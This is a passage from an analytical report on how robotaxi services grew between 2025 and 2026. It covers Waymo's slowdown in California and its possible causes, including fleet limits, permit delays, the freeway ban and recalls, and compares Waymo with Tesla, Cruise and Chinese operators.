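Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, nevertheless wrote in October that the race with Waymo in Austin "was never a real contest." He was responding to a chart that showed Tesla driving 438,000 miles in the city in one week and Waymo driving 406,000. As Lambert pointed out, the Tesla figure was for the latest week, its best ever, while the Waymo figure was an average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage months later. The chart shows that Tesla had caught up with Waymo's spring mileage in Austin, but not which company was ahead in October.

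Nobody outside Tesla knows how many rides those miles represent. If its trips are about as long as Waymo's, and its cars drive about as many empty miles, 558,000 miles would be about 70,000 to 80,000 rides a week. Waymo was at that level in the summer of 2024, so by this rough estimate Tesla was a little over two years behind.

On 2 December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that included miles with a safety monitor, but it probably did. The driverless total was about 3.3 million miles on 21 October, so to reach 10 million six weeks later Tesla would have had to increase its weekly driverless miles by about 20% every week. That is possible, since its fleet was growing fast, but Tesla would presumably have mentioned that all 10 million miles were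 driverless.

Kothari also compares Tesla's milestone with Waymo's first 10 million miles, which took ten years. This makes Tesla look much quicker than it was, because Waymo's ten years included most of its software development, with test drivers at the wheel. Tesla developed its software largely by having customers supervise it in their private cars, and the robotaxi total excludes those miles.

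Counts of Tesla's fleet differ. Texas keeps a register of vehicles that companies may run without a driver, and by 4 December Tesla had 1,958 on it. Of these, 1,224 were Cybercabs, two-seat cars that Tesla builds without a steering wheel or pedals, and the rest were Model Ys. Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that combines official data with sightings, put Tesla's fleet at a little over 1,300 vehicles across all its cities.

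Many of the registered cars may not be carrying passengers yet. In late November, riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs Tesla had registered in Texas (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Riders will miss some cars, so the number in service was probably higher. Waymo has also registered more vehicles than it has in service. It had 1,297 on the Texas register in November, but only about 500 in its four Texas cities in the September count.

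Because of Tesla's arrival, growth in the national industry has probably slowed less than growth at Waymo, its largest company. If Waymo had not grown at all between the spring and October, Tesla alone would have raised the two companies' combined driverless miles by about 14%.

### Zoox and the Chinese services

Zoox, which Amazon owns, is much smaller than either. It designed its own vehicle, a symmetrical pod with facing seats and no steering wheel. It opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and began taking selected riders in San Francisco that November, with about 50 vehicles between the two cities. In March 2026, when Waymo was already operating in ten markets, Zoox announced tests in Austin and Miami. Rides were free at first because federal rules require special permission to charge for trips in a vehicle without manual controls. Zoox started charging in Las Vegas in August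 2026.

Waymo's closest match is Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese search company Baidu. Apollo Go reported 3.1 million driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week. In its best week that October, it gave more than 250,000, a level Waymo had reached six months earlier. Apollo Go's quarterly ridership had more than tripled from the same quarter of 2024, when it gave just under a million rides, some with a safety operator aboard. Waymo's annual total also more than tripled in 2025.

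Baidu reported a total of 22 cities, including some outside mainland China, though it did not offer driverless rides to the public in all of them. Much of its ridership came from Wuhan, where it had built up a fleet of several hundred cars.

Pony.ai, a company with roots in both California and China, had 961 robotaxis in November 2025, up from about 270 at the start of the year. It operated mainly in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and aimed to have more than 3,000 cars by the end of 2026. Pony.ai reported that its newest cars in Guangzhou averaged 23 orders a day. Waymo's cars average almost exactly the same number, in a very different market with much higher fares. The similarity may reflect how many trips a car can fit into a day between charging, cleaning and driving to the next passenger.

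WeRide, based in Guangzhou, had about 750 robotaxis on the same date. Its best-known service abroad is in Abu Dhabi, where it obtained a permit for commercial driverless rides in October 2025 and offers them through Uber.

These Chinese figures are a year old and, at 2025's growth rates, could be far out of date. Still, they show that Apollo Go and Pony.ai grew about as fast as Waymo or faster in 2024 and 2025, with different cars and software and under different regulators. This makes it more likely that the technology had reached the point where a well-funded company could expand quickly. Waymo's expansion has since slowed, and finding out whether expansion in China has slowed too would help show how far American conditions are to blame.

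### Cruise

In the summer of 2023, Cruise looked like it could lead the American market. General Motors had bought it in 2016 and invested billions of dollars in it. The permit Cruise received in June 2022 had covered 30 cars at night in part of San Francisco. A little over a year later, it could charge for rides across the city at any hour, was also operating in Phoenix and Austin, and was preparing to open in several more cities. It had told investors to expect a billion dollars in revenue in 2025.

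Cruise's cars had already blocked streets and obstructed firefighters. A week after the state commission gave Cruise permission to expand in August 2023, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then told the company to halve its San Francisco fleet while the department investigated.

On 2 October, a car with a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software, which had assessed the collision incorrectly, then began to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting what happened. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere.

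In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, which suggests how large its fleet had grown, and its chief executive resigned. In December it laid off about a quarter of its staff. It put some cars back on the road with safety drivers in 2024, but it never again carried the public without them. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and later merged what was left of Cruise into its driver-assistance work.

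Up to September 2023, Cruise's record would have looked like the bottom of an S-curve. Its permits, cars and cities were all increasing quickly, and a logistic curve fitted to the numbers would have forecast either more growth or a gradual leveling off. Its service then dropped to zero in one week, which an S-curve cannot represent and the growth rate did not predict. The fast expansion may even have made the drop more likely, since more cars on more streets meant more chances for a rare failure.

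Because Cruise shut down its robotaxi service, forecasts based only on the surviving companies' growth are also subject to survivorship bias. Waymo's growth looks smooth partly because Waymo kept operating. In 2022, a forecaster choosing one robotaxi company to follow could as reasonably have chosen Cruise, whose paid driverless service lasted about sixteen months.

Waymo kept operating in San Francisco after Cruise left. By August 2024, ten months after Cruise's suspension, Waymo was giving 100,000 paid rides a week across its cities.

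## What do San Francisco and the rest of California show?

California offers the best evidence on robotaxi growth because companies there must report their trips to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) every quarter. Elsewhere, outsiders mostly depend on milestones that companies choose to announce. The CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* requires companies to file about a month after each quarter ends. Their reports cover trips, miles driven with and without passengers, the availability of wheelchair-accessible rides, collisions, complaints, and times when a car stopped when it should have been moving.

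A company can redact anything it considers confidential until the commission rules on its claim. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of every report it has filed since 2022 under its deployment permit, which allows it to charge fares, and the commission still lists all of those claims as under review. Hubbard notes that the redactions include the number of trips in each census tract. Without those numbers, outsiders can't divide California's total between San Francisco and Los Angeles, so even the best public record of robotaxi use combines the adoption curves of different cities.

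Waymo has been the only company reporting paid driverless trips in California since Cruise suspended its service in October 2023. Zoox's rides in San Francisco are free because it has only a pilot permit. Tesla's supervised Bay Area service runs under the same kind of license as a limousine company, so Tesla doesn't file these trip reports, according to The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026).

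The commission's trip count includes a small share of unpaid trips. In 2025, between 95.5% and 96.1% of Waymo's trips carried a fare, depending on the quarter (Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data*). If that was still true in September 2026, about 341,000 of the 357,000 weekly trips in the state were paid, as were about 610,000 of the estimated 640,000 weekly rides nationwide.

### Three years of trips

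Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows that passengers traveled less than half a million miles a month from August 2023, when the data begins, until mid-2024. In September 2025, they traveled nearly five million. These are passenger miles, so a four-mile ride shared by two people counts as eight.

Waymo's trips in California grew about 26-fold over two years and threefold in the second of those years, according to The Overhead Wire's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo's Deadheading and Utilization*. They must therefore have grown almost ninefold in the first. Percentage growth was faster in the first year, even though that year looks flat on a chart because trips started from a tiny base.

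The table shows weekly trips from the end of 2024. The first figure comes from The Road to Autonomy, and the second from a monthly total in CleanTechnica's *Waymo at Nearly 1 Million Paid Trips a Month in California* (2025). The figure for late 2025 is the number of ride requests listed by Robotaxi Tracker multiplied by the share that Waymo fulfilled. The others are either Hubbard's own figures or calculated from his totals and percentages.

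| Period | Trips a week in California |
| --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | 122,000 |
| May 2025 | 198,000 |
| September 2025 | 238,000 |
| October to December 2025 | 283,000 |
| April 2026 | 330,000 |
| May 2026 | 325,000 |
| June 2026 | 315,000 |
| July and August 2026 | 288,000 |
| September 2026 | 357,000 |

Trips nearly doubled in the first nine months of 2025. They rose another 50% over the next twelve months, mostly before April 2026. The September 2026 record was only 8% above April's peak.

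Hubbard's newsletter, *The Driverless Digest*, has followed the slowdown in four articles. The first found that growth slowed in the first quarter of 2026. In the second, Matthew Raifman argued that the curve was flattening, but that weak demand did not fully explain it. The third found that weekly trips fell in May and June, though May still set a monthly record at the time because it is a day longer than April. Hubbard suspected that the cause was Waymo's suspension of freeway driving that spring, and he planned to look for a rebound in trips and a recovery in their average length in the next report.

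Both happened. The average ride lengthened from 3.93 to 4.25 miles in the third quarter, and September's trips were about 24% above the July and August average. This is decent evidence for Hubbard's explanation, since he named the tests in advance, but it isn't conclusive, because freeways weren't the only change around then. For example, Waymo opened in San Diego on 1 September, though its few dozen cars there could hardly have supplied more than about 8,000 of the 69,000 extra weekly trips.

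Some of the summer dip may also be an artifact of how Waymo files its reports. In June it began picking up riders in its new van, the Ojai, but California did not yet let it charge for those rides (Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026)). The commission approved the van for paid service on 14 August (CPUC (2026)). Companies file separate reports for pilot and deployment permits. If Waymo put the free rides in its pilot report, a count based on the deployment report would have missed them in July but included the van's paid rides in September. It is unclear how many free rides there were.

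Even if the dip was partly an artifact, growth had slowed a great deal. Waymo gave about 4.08 million rides in the third quarter of 2026, only 10% more than in the last quarter of 2025. Rides had grown about 40% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. That jump was unusually large because, as Raifman found, the Los Angeles protests of 2025 had depressed ridership until September. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) reports that protesters there set Waymo cars on fire. The weak summer of 2025 also makes growth to the summer of 2026 look stronger, so Hubbard prefers to compare September 2025 with September 2026.

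The Road to Autonomy predicted in August that trips would pass two million a month by the first quarter of 2027. That would take a rise of about 31% from September's 1.53 million in six months. California's trips rose by that much between September 2025 and the following spring, so the prediction is plausible if nothing else interrupts the service.

### Nearly half the miles are empty

Rides fell 3% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the distance Waymo's cars drove in California rose 18%, to 33.3 million miles. Most of the extra miles were driven without a rider. Hubbard reports that the share of miles with no rider aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. His figures imply an average of 3.9 empty miles per ride in the third quarter, up from about 2.8 in the second.

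This reversed a long improvement. The empty share fell from 51.5% in January 2024 to 44.3% in September 2025, according to The Overhead Wire, and it kept falling until the spring of 2026. A taxi service should become more efficient as it grows, because the next passenger is usually closer when there are more riders and cars.

One explanation is that Waymo had more cars than its riders needed. The commission listed 1,429 Waymo vehicles in California around the start of September 2025, according to Particle's *Waymo Fleet Jumps in California as Tesla Extends Austin Robotaxi Service*. By September 2026 there were at least 2,100. Based on those two counts, each car gave about 24 rides a day in September 2025, 20 in July and August 2026, and 24 in September 2026. So the fleet seems to have been too big for demand in July and August 2026, but not in September.

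However, Waymo kept its surplus cars driving instead of parking them. Its mileage nearly doubled in a year while its Californian fleet grew by about half, so each car drove perhaps a third farther. Miles with no ride assigned rose 50% in a single quarter, so long trips to pick up passengers were not the main cause of the latest increase.

That fits the other main explanation, that Waymo was preparing to open new areas. The commission's August approval covers 18 counties with about 25 million residents, and the number of census tracts in Waymo's report rose from 1,796 to 6,298. Waymo may have been using its cars to learn the roads there before carrying passengers. Hubbard adds a third possibility, that Waymo spread its cars less efficiently because freeways were only partly open.

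If Waymo is driving empty miles to prepare new areas, rides should increase later. If it has more cars than riders need, adding cars will not restore its old growth rate. The summer figures for rides per car suggest a surplus of cars, while the mileage per car suggests preparation, so both were probably factors. A breakdown of empty miles by location would help show how much each contributed, as will the report for October to December, which is due on 1 February 2027.

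Empty miles cost money even without a driver to pay. Waymo's remote assistance staff helped cars that had stopped 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times for every hundred rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the second quarter, which suggests that a car needs about as much help when empty as when carrying a passenger.

### Waymo's share of ride-hailing in San Francisco

Waymo's 1,200 or more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area served more than 330 square miles in September 2026, according to figures Herger republished. That is about seven times the area of the city of San Francisco. The Los Angeles service area was more than 120 square miles.

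Estimates of its share of the ride-hailing market, where it competes with Uber and Lyft, vary a lot:

- Around 1% of San Francisco's ride-hailing spending in the summer of 2023, and over 14% in the first two weeks of January 2025. These come from card payments, in Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025).
- About 22% at the end of 2024, level with Lyft, according to Donnelly (2025), in *Waymo and Lyft now have the same market share in San Francisco*.
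- 27% in April 2025. This estimate is from YipitData, a firm that analyzes emailed receipts, and the investment firm BOND reproduced it in a slide deck.
- 15% in June 2026, again from YipitData.

Donnelly's figure and the card-spending figure date from only weeks apart, and the most likely reason they differ is that they cover different areas. Donnelly counts only rides that start and end inside Waymo's service area, which excludes airport trips. Waymo can compete for every ride inside that area, so its share there is bound to be higher.

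YipitData's 27% figure likewise covers only Waymo's operating zone at the time. The 15% figure is the most recent available. It comes from a Business Insider article, which *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) summarizes in Russian. The Business Insider article also puts Waymo's June share at 15% in Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix.

Waymo's share of San Francisco is very unlikely to have almost halved, despite the 27% and 15% figures. Its trips in California rose by well over half between the spring of 2025 and June 2026, so the whole market would have had to roughly triple for its share to halve. Darth Sahara points out that Waymo kept enlarging its zone, so the two percentages cover different areas. The added territory is suburban and has had the service for less time, so it probably lowers the average.

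Prices also affect Waymo's share in YipitData's figures, which measure the value of bookings. Between April 2025 and early 2026, Waymo's average price in San Francisco fell 3.6%, while Uber's rose 12% and Lyft's 7%, according to The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers. Waymo could therefore carry a growing share of passengers while its share of spending stayed the same.

Waymo appears to have between a seventh and a quarter of ride-hailing in the parts of San Francisco it has served longest, and a smaller share farther out. That is a large share for a service that had 1% three years ago.

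### What has happened to human drivers

Human drivers' measured loss of work is much smaller than the seventh that might be expected if robotaxis take a seventh of a city's bookings. Gridwise, a company that tracks ride-hailing drivers' earnings, compared five areas that had robotaxis (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) with the country as a whole. Trips per hour fell 5.3% in the five areas and 2.6% nationwide (Gridwise Analytics, 2026). These declines are from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 (Quartz, 2026).

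Earlier Gridwise figures, on drivers' pay, looked worse. Ghauri (2025), in *The robots arrive, and human drivers take a 6.9% pay cut*, reports that pay fell 6.9% in San Francisco and 4.7% in Los Angeles while rising 1% nationwide. The deepest cut was in the city with the most robotaxis, which suggests that they may have contributed. But Austin had the second-deepest cut, 5.3%, with far fewer robotaxis than Los Angeles.

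Pay also fell in places without robotaxis. According to The Rideshare Guy, gig workers' earnings fell in 12 of 15 large metropolitan areas in 2025. At most five of those 15 were in Gridwise's robotaxi group, so at least seven of the declines must have had another main cause.

In an analysis published in October 2026, Gridwise found that Los Angeles drivers had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*). This finding alone doesn't show that the work pays worse, because someone who works fewer hours earns less in total even at the same hourly rate. Drivers may be leaving because there are fewer passengers, or cutting back for unrelated reasons.

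Uber and Lyft seem to have absorbed part of the pressure themselves. Over two years, the share of each fare they keep fell 17.6% in the robotaxi cities and rose 6.9% nationwide, according to Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. In San Francisco it fell 46%. Bonus pay per trip nearly tripled in the robotaxi cities and rose 41% nationwide. Companies competing for passengers and drivers might well behave like this, but Gridwise cautions that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other factors in those markets.

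YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used passengers' receipts to compare established Uber customers in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix: 268 who first used Waymo in the second half of 2025 and 9,493 who never used it. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell 13.8% among the Waymo users and 13.2% among the others, so trying Waymo made almost no difference to how much people cut back on Uber.

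The Waymo users' total rides across Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose from 22.8 to 25.3 trips in six months, while the other group's fell from 12.9 to 11.4. Most of the Waymo rides appear to have replaced a walk, a bus ride or a drive in the user's own car, or to have been trips the user would not otherwise have made.

That would explain why drivers have lost less work than Waymo's market share suggests. But the evidence is thin. The Waymo users chose to try it, perhaps because they had started going out more, and without Waymo they might have taken more Uber rides instead of fewer. They were also already unusually heavy customers, taking 72% more Uber trips than the comparison group, so we can infer little from the estimate about people who start using robotaxis later.

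Robotaxis have probably reduced Californian drivers' work by a few percent so far. A much more precise estimate would need data on drivers' hours, trips and net pay within Waymo's service area, but Darth Sahara notes that nobody has published these together.

### Early adopters or the mainstream?

In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* judged that robotaxis in this market had moved beyond early adopters into the mainstream. In Everett Rogers's model of how innovations spread, that shift comes after the first 16% of eventual adopters, when the early majority starts adopting and the S-curve enters its steep part.

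Judged by everyday use, the newspaper had a good case. Waymo had overtaken Lyft in the part of San Francisco it served, anyone there could use it, and residents had stopped staring at the cars. Its waiting times have since come close to its rivals'. The Rideshare Guy's comparison in early 2026 put the average wait at 5.7 minutes for Waymo, 5.1 for Lyft and 3.2 for Uber.

Waymo's market share is much weaker evidence about the adoption curve. Rogers counted people, but market share measures spending, so a small number of frequent riders can produce a large share. The people in YipitData's study who started using Waymo in late 2025 still used ride-hailing far more than average, which is more typical of early adopters than of a majority.

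User growth has also slowed. Apptopia (2026) estimates that annual growth in the number of people using Waymo's app each month fell from 79% in January 2026 to 15% in June. These figures are national and presumably miss people who book a Waymo through Uber's app in Austin and Atlanta. Even so, California's trips were up roughly 64% in May, so much of the recent growth probably came from existing customers riding more often.

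The commission's trip counts allow a more direct test. An S-curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling, so if robotaxis had entered the steep part in 2025, weekly trips in California should have grown by more each month afterward. They grew by an average of about 13,000 a month in the first nine months of 2025, but by about 10,000 a month over the following year, even with September's record included. Either Waymo is already more than halfway to a low ceiling in the parts of California it serves, or something other than weak demand slowed its growth in 2026.

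## Why did growth slow in 2026, and are the causes temporary?

Waymo's growth in California slowed in two stages. Trips rose by nearly 8% a month in the first nine months of 2025 and by about 5% a month from then until April 2026. They then fell over the summer before setting a record in September. Growth had already slowed well before Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026, so the freeway stoppage can't explain the whole slowdown.

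Some of the possible causes only delay growth. For instance, if Waymo is short of cars, growth should pick up once a factory delivers more. Other causes, such as a permanent ban on driverless cars in a large city, would reduce how large deployment can eventually get.

### Too few cars

Until 2026 nearly all of Waymo's robotaxis were Jaguar I-Paces, and Jaguar no longer makes that car. In May 2025 Waymo had about 1,500 robotaxis and planned to install its driving system in about 2,000 more Jaguars by the end of 2026. It used up that stock early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, counts 3,871 vehicles with the Jaguars' generation of driving system by May 2026. Further growth depended on the Ojai, the Chinese-made Zeekr van under a new name, as Waymo explained to California's regulators.

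Waymo had 3,067 driverless vehicles in December 2025, 3,791 in April 2026 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), and 4,488 by November 2026 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The fleet doubled in the last seven months of the Jaguar expansion in 2025, but grew only 18% in the seven months after April 2026.

The Ojai should eventually be cheaper to equip than the Jaguar, since it carries 13 cameras instead of 29. Waymo doesn't publish what either vehicle costs, and trade rules could cancel the saving. The United States has charged a 100% tariff on Chinese-made electric cars since 2024. A Commerce Department rule also restricts Chinese software in internet-connected cars from model year 2027, and Chinese hardware later. Waymo imports the Ojai vans without a driving system and installs its own, which may keep them legal, but a stricter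 rule could end the imports and leave Waymo much more dependent on Hyundai's cars.

A shortage of cars delays growth without reducing the level it can eventually reach. A shortage fits the national figures well, but it doesn't fit the summer figures from California, where each car gave about 20 rides a day instead of 24. A company short of cars would normally keep its cars busier than that.

### Waiting for permission

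A robotaxi company needs two approvals to charge for driverless rides in a new part of California or in a new kind of vehicle. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use the roads. The California Public Utilities Commission then reviews the company's passenger safety plan. The commission's letter approving the Ojai and the new areas, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), gives the dates for this expansion and two earlier ones.

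| DMV approval | Waymo's application to the commission | Commission approval | Days Waymo took to apply | Days the commission took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 8 | 42 |
| 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 9 | 54 |
| 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 68 | 198 |

If both had moved as fast as in 2025, Waymo would have received approval by about 23 January 2026. The delay was almost seven months, about two of them because Waymo applied late.

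San Diego's public transit agency and its taxicab advisory committee protested Waymo's plan. The agency feared that stalled robotaxis would block its trolley tracks, and it wanted local governments to have a say in whether the cars came. Commission staff ruled that the protests objected to state policy, which staff had no power to reconsider. But on 1 May, three months after Waymo applied, staff asked the company how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and what it did during major disruptions. They approved the plan three months after Waymo answered.

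In July Ars Technica described the holdup as slowing Waymo's expansion, and it did delay the San Diego launch. Waymo had planned to start carrying riders there in mid-2026, according to CBS News, but began on 1 September. The missing approval also kept Ojai rides in California free until August.

The effect on the van's rollout is less clear. On 19 August, five days after the approval, Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Washenko (2026), in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). California's commission has no authority in Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo may have wanted to launch in all three cities at once, or the vans may not have been ready much earlier.

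This delay is over. Legal restrictions could still limit how far deployment eventually grows elsewhere, above all in New York, whose traffic law has long required a human driver. But New York's law can't be why growth slowed in 2026, because the state was just as closed to Waymo when the company's rides were doubling every five months.

### Freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Freeways make trips to an airport or a distant suburb much quicker. They also have construction zones, where crews work close to fast traffic and the usable lanes can change overnight.

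In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving while it improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo blamed software that either failed to recognize the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. It restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, started updating the software on 16 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

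The pause fits the summer dip and September rebound in California's trips, as Hubbard suspected. But trips were lowest in July and August, after Waymo had begun returning to freeways. Waymo may have reopened the routes slowly, or riders who had switched to Uber may have been slow to come back.

Trips reached a record 357,000 a week in September, but that was 14% below the roughly 417,000 they would have reached if they had kept growing at 5% a month after April. Freeways can explain much of the summer dip, but probably not all of that gap.

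The June fix didn't solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard and said they had continued despite the changes Waymo made after May, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

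The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered these rides in only five of its operating areas. Those five include its three largest markets, so the pause affects most of its fleet.

The DMV has given no date for lifting the ban, but says it will do so when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. In late November Waymo still had no final fix for the defect, which had led its cars to enter closed freeway lanes 11 times (Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The spring restriction lasted a little over five weeks, but expecting this ban to end as quickly would be optimistic, because the regulator can now cite a failed repair.

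Waymo can grow without freeway rides, since it passed 250,000 rides a week before it offered them to the public. But a service confined to surface streets is a poor substitute for a private car in much of suburban America, so a lasting freeway ban would considerably reduce how large Waymo could become.

### Recalls and a power cut

A recall is usually less serious for a robotaxi company than it sounds. Waymo can often complete one without taking any cars out of service, because it owns all its cars and can update their software remotely.

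The December 2025 recall was of this kind. Some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). Two federal agencies, NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, investigated. The risk to children made this one of Waymo's most serious failures, but there is no sign that it reduced the number of rides.

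A recall in May 2026 restricted service. On 20 April an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit and slowed down, but still drove into the water. That day Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall. The restriction must prevent some rides during storms, and it could matter more as Waymo expands in cities such as Houston and Miami, where heavy rain is common.

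The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a different weakness. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. That Saturday they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Requests for confirmation piled up faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended service in the area.

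Waymo said afterward that it had set up these confirmation requests when its fleet was small, and that it would now give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, compared the requests to a debugging feature that Waymo should have made unnecessary before deploying so many cars.

The blackout interrupted service only briefly, but it may have slowed expansion indirectly. San Diego's transit agency cited it in its protest, and the commission later asked about this kind of disruption. California has also tightened its rules for all driverless cars. Companies must now answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and local officials can order the cars out of an emergency zone, according to Sierra Daily News. These rules add some cost, but they also let officials deal with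 a local emergency without suspending a whole service.

### The crash record

Despite these incidents, Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, or about 180 in total instead of about 1,020. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent.

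Waymo counts its own injury crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, including crashes that were someone else's fault. It calculates the rate for human drivers from police records and traffic volumes in the same counties, weighted toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

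An earlier version of the analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, passed peer review (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*).

Waymo's injury crash rate was 65% lower than human drivers' in Los Angeles and 90% lower in San Francisco. The reductions differ mostly because human drivers had 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo had fewer than 0.9 in both.

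Waymo's comparison with human drivers doesn't adjust for time of day, and its human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober professional would be harder to beat. But an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed 68% less often than human drivers over about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). Austin was an exception, judging by the headline of CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), although Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

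The injury figures don't settle the argument about freeways, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways and its method counts only crashes. If a car drives through a construction zone and hits nobody, the incident doesn't appear in the figures, but the DMV has good reason to worry that a car could hit a road crew next time. So Waymo could lose access to freeways even if its cars are far safer than human drivers on average.

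### What a ride costs

If Waymo lost money on every extra ride, it would have a reason to hold back growth. Brooks expects that how often people have to intervene will determine whether robotaxis become profitable.

In California, remote staff helped stopped cars about four times for every hundred rides in the third quarter of 2026. That comes to about 1,760 times a day, or once every 206 miles. If each case took three minutes, which is a guess, the work would fill about eleven eight-hour shifts a day for a fleet of at least 2,100 cars. These figures leave out any help staff gave to moving cars, but the average workload looks manageable.

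Peaks in requests are harder to staff for. If only a quarter of the traffic signals that went dark in the San Francisco power cut had led to a request, the city would have produced as many requests in a day as all of California did on a normal day in 2026.

Waymo also pays people to go out to its cars. Brooks describes an app called Honk, through which gig workers earn around $20 for a simple job such as closing a door a passenger left open. Even if every stop that needed remote help also needed a $20 visit, the visits would add only about 80 cents to the average cost of a ride. Towing, cleaning, charging and the car itself probably cost much more.

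Nobody outside Alphabet can say whether an average ride makes a profit. The division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter, when Waymo gave perhaps 7.4 million rides nationwide. The loss works out to roughly $275 a ride, but it includes research, preparations for new cities and the losses of unrelated businesses, so it is a poor guide to what one more ride costs.

Waymo's fares in San Francisco are slightly better evidence of whether high costs slowed growth, and they fell a little while Uber's and Lyft's rose. A company restricting rides to limit its losses would more likely have raised its fares, and would be unlikely to borrow billions of dollars partly to buy more cars, as Waymo did. High costs may well determine how cheap robotaxis can become, and therefore how widely they are eventually used, but there is no good evidence that costs slowed growth in 2026.

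### Too few riders

We would expect long waits, busy cars, rising fares and a falling share of empty miles if Waymo had too few cars for its riders, and the opposite if it had too few riders.

The evidence is mixed on whether supply or demand limited growth. San Franciscans still waited longer for a Waymo than for an Uber in early 2026, which suggests too few cars, or cars in the wrong places. Waymo's falling fares and California's emptier cars in the summer point toward too few riders, though by September the cars were as busy as they had been a year earlier.

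The freeway pause may also have caused the summer shortage of riders. Someone going from San Francisco to San José would probably not choose a robotaxi that had to take surface streets the whole way. If so, demand should recover when freeway service resumes.

The slower growth in the number of people using Waymo's app is harder to explain away because it began before the May pause. By then, most people in the oldest service areas who wanted to try a robotaxi may already have done so. New cities would normally supply more first-time users, but Waymo opened most of them with only a few dozen cars each, and the seven-month permit delay kept it from expanding within California. Limited demand in the original areas and too little expansion into new ones would therefore look much the same in the figures.

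### Which causes have the strongest evidence?

1. The freeway pause is the best-supported cause of the summer dip in California. The November ban will provide another test: if trips fall again in the report for October to December, the case will be much stronger. Each pause is temporary, but the underlying fault has now outlasted one repair.
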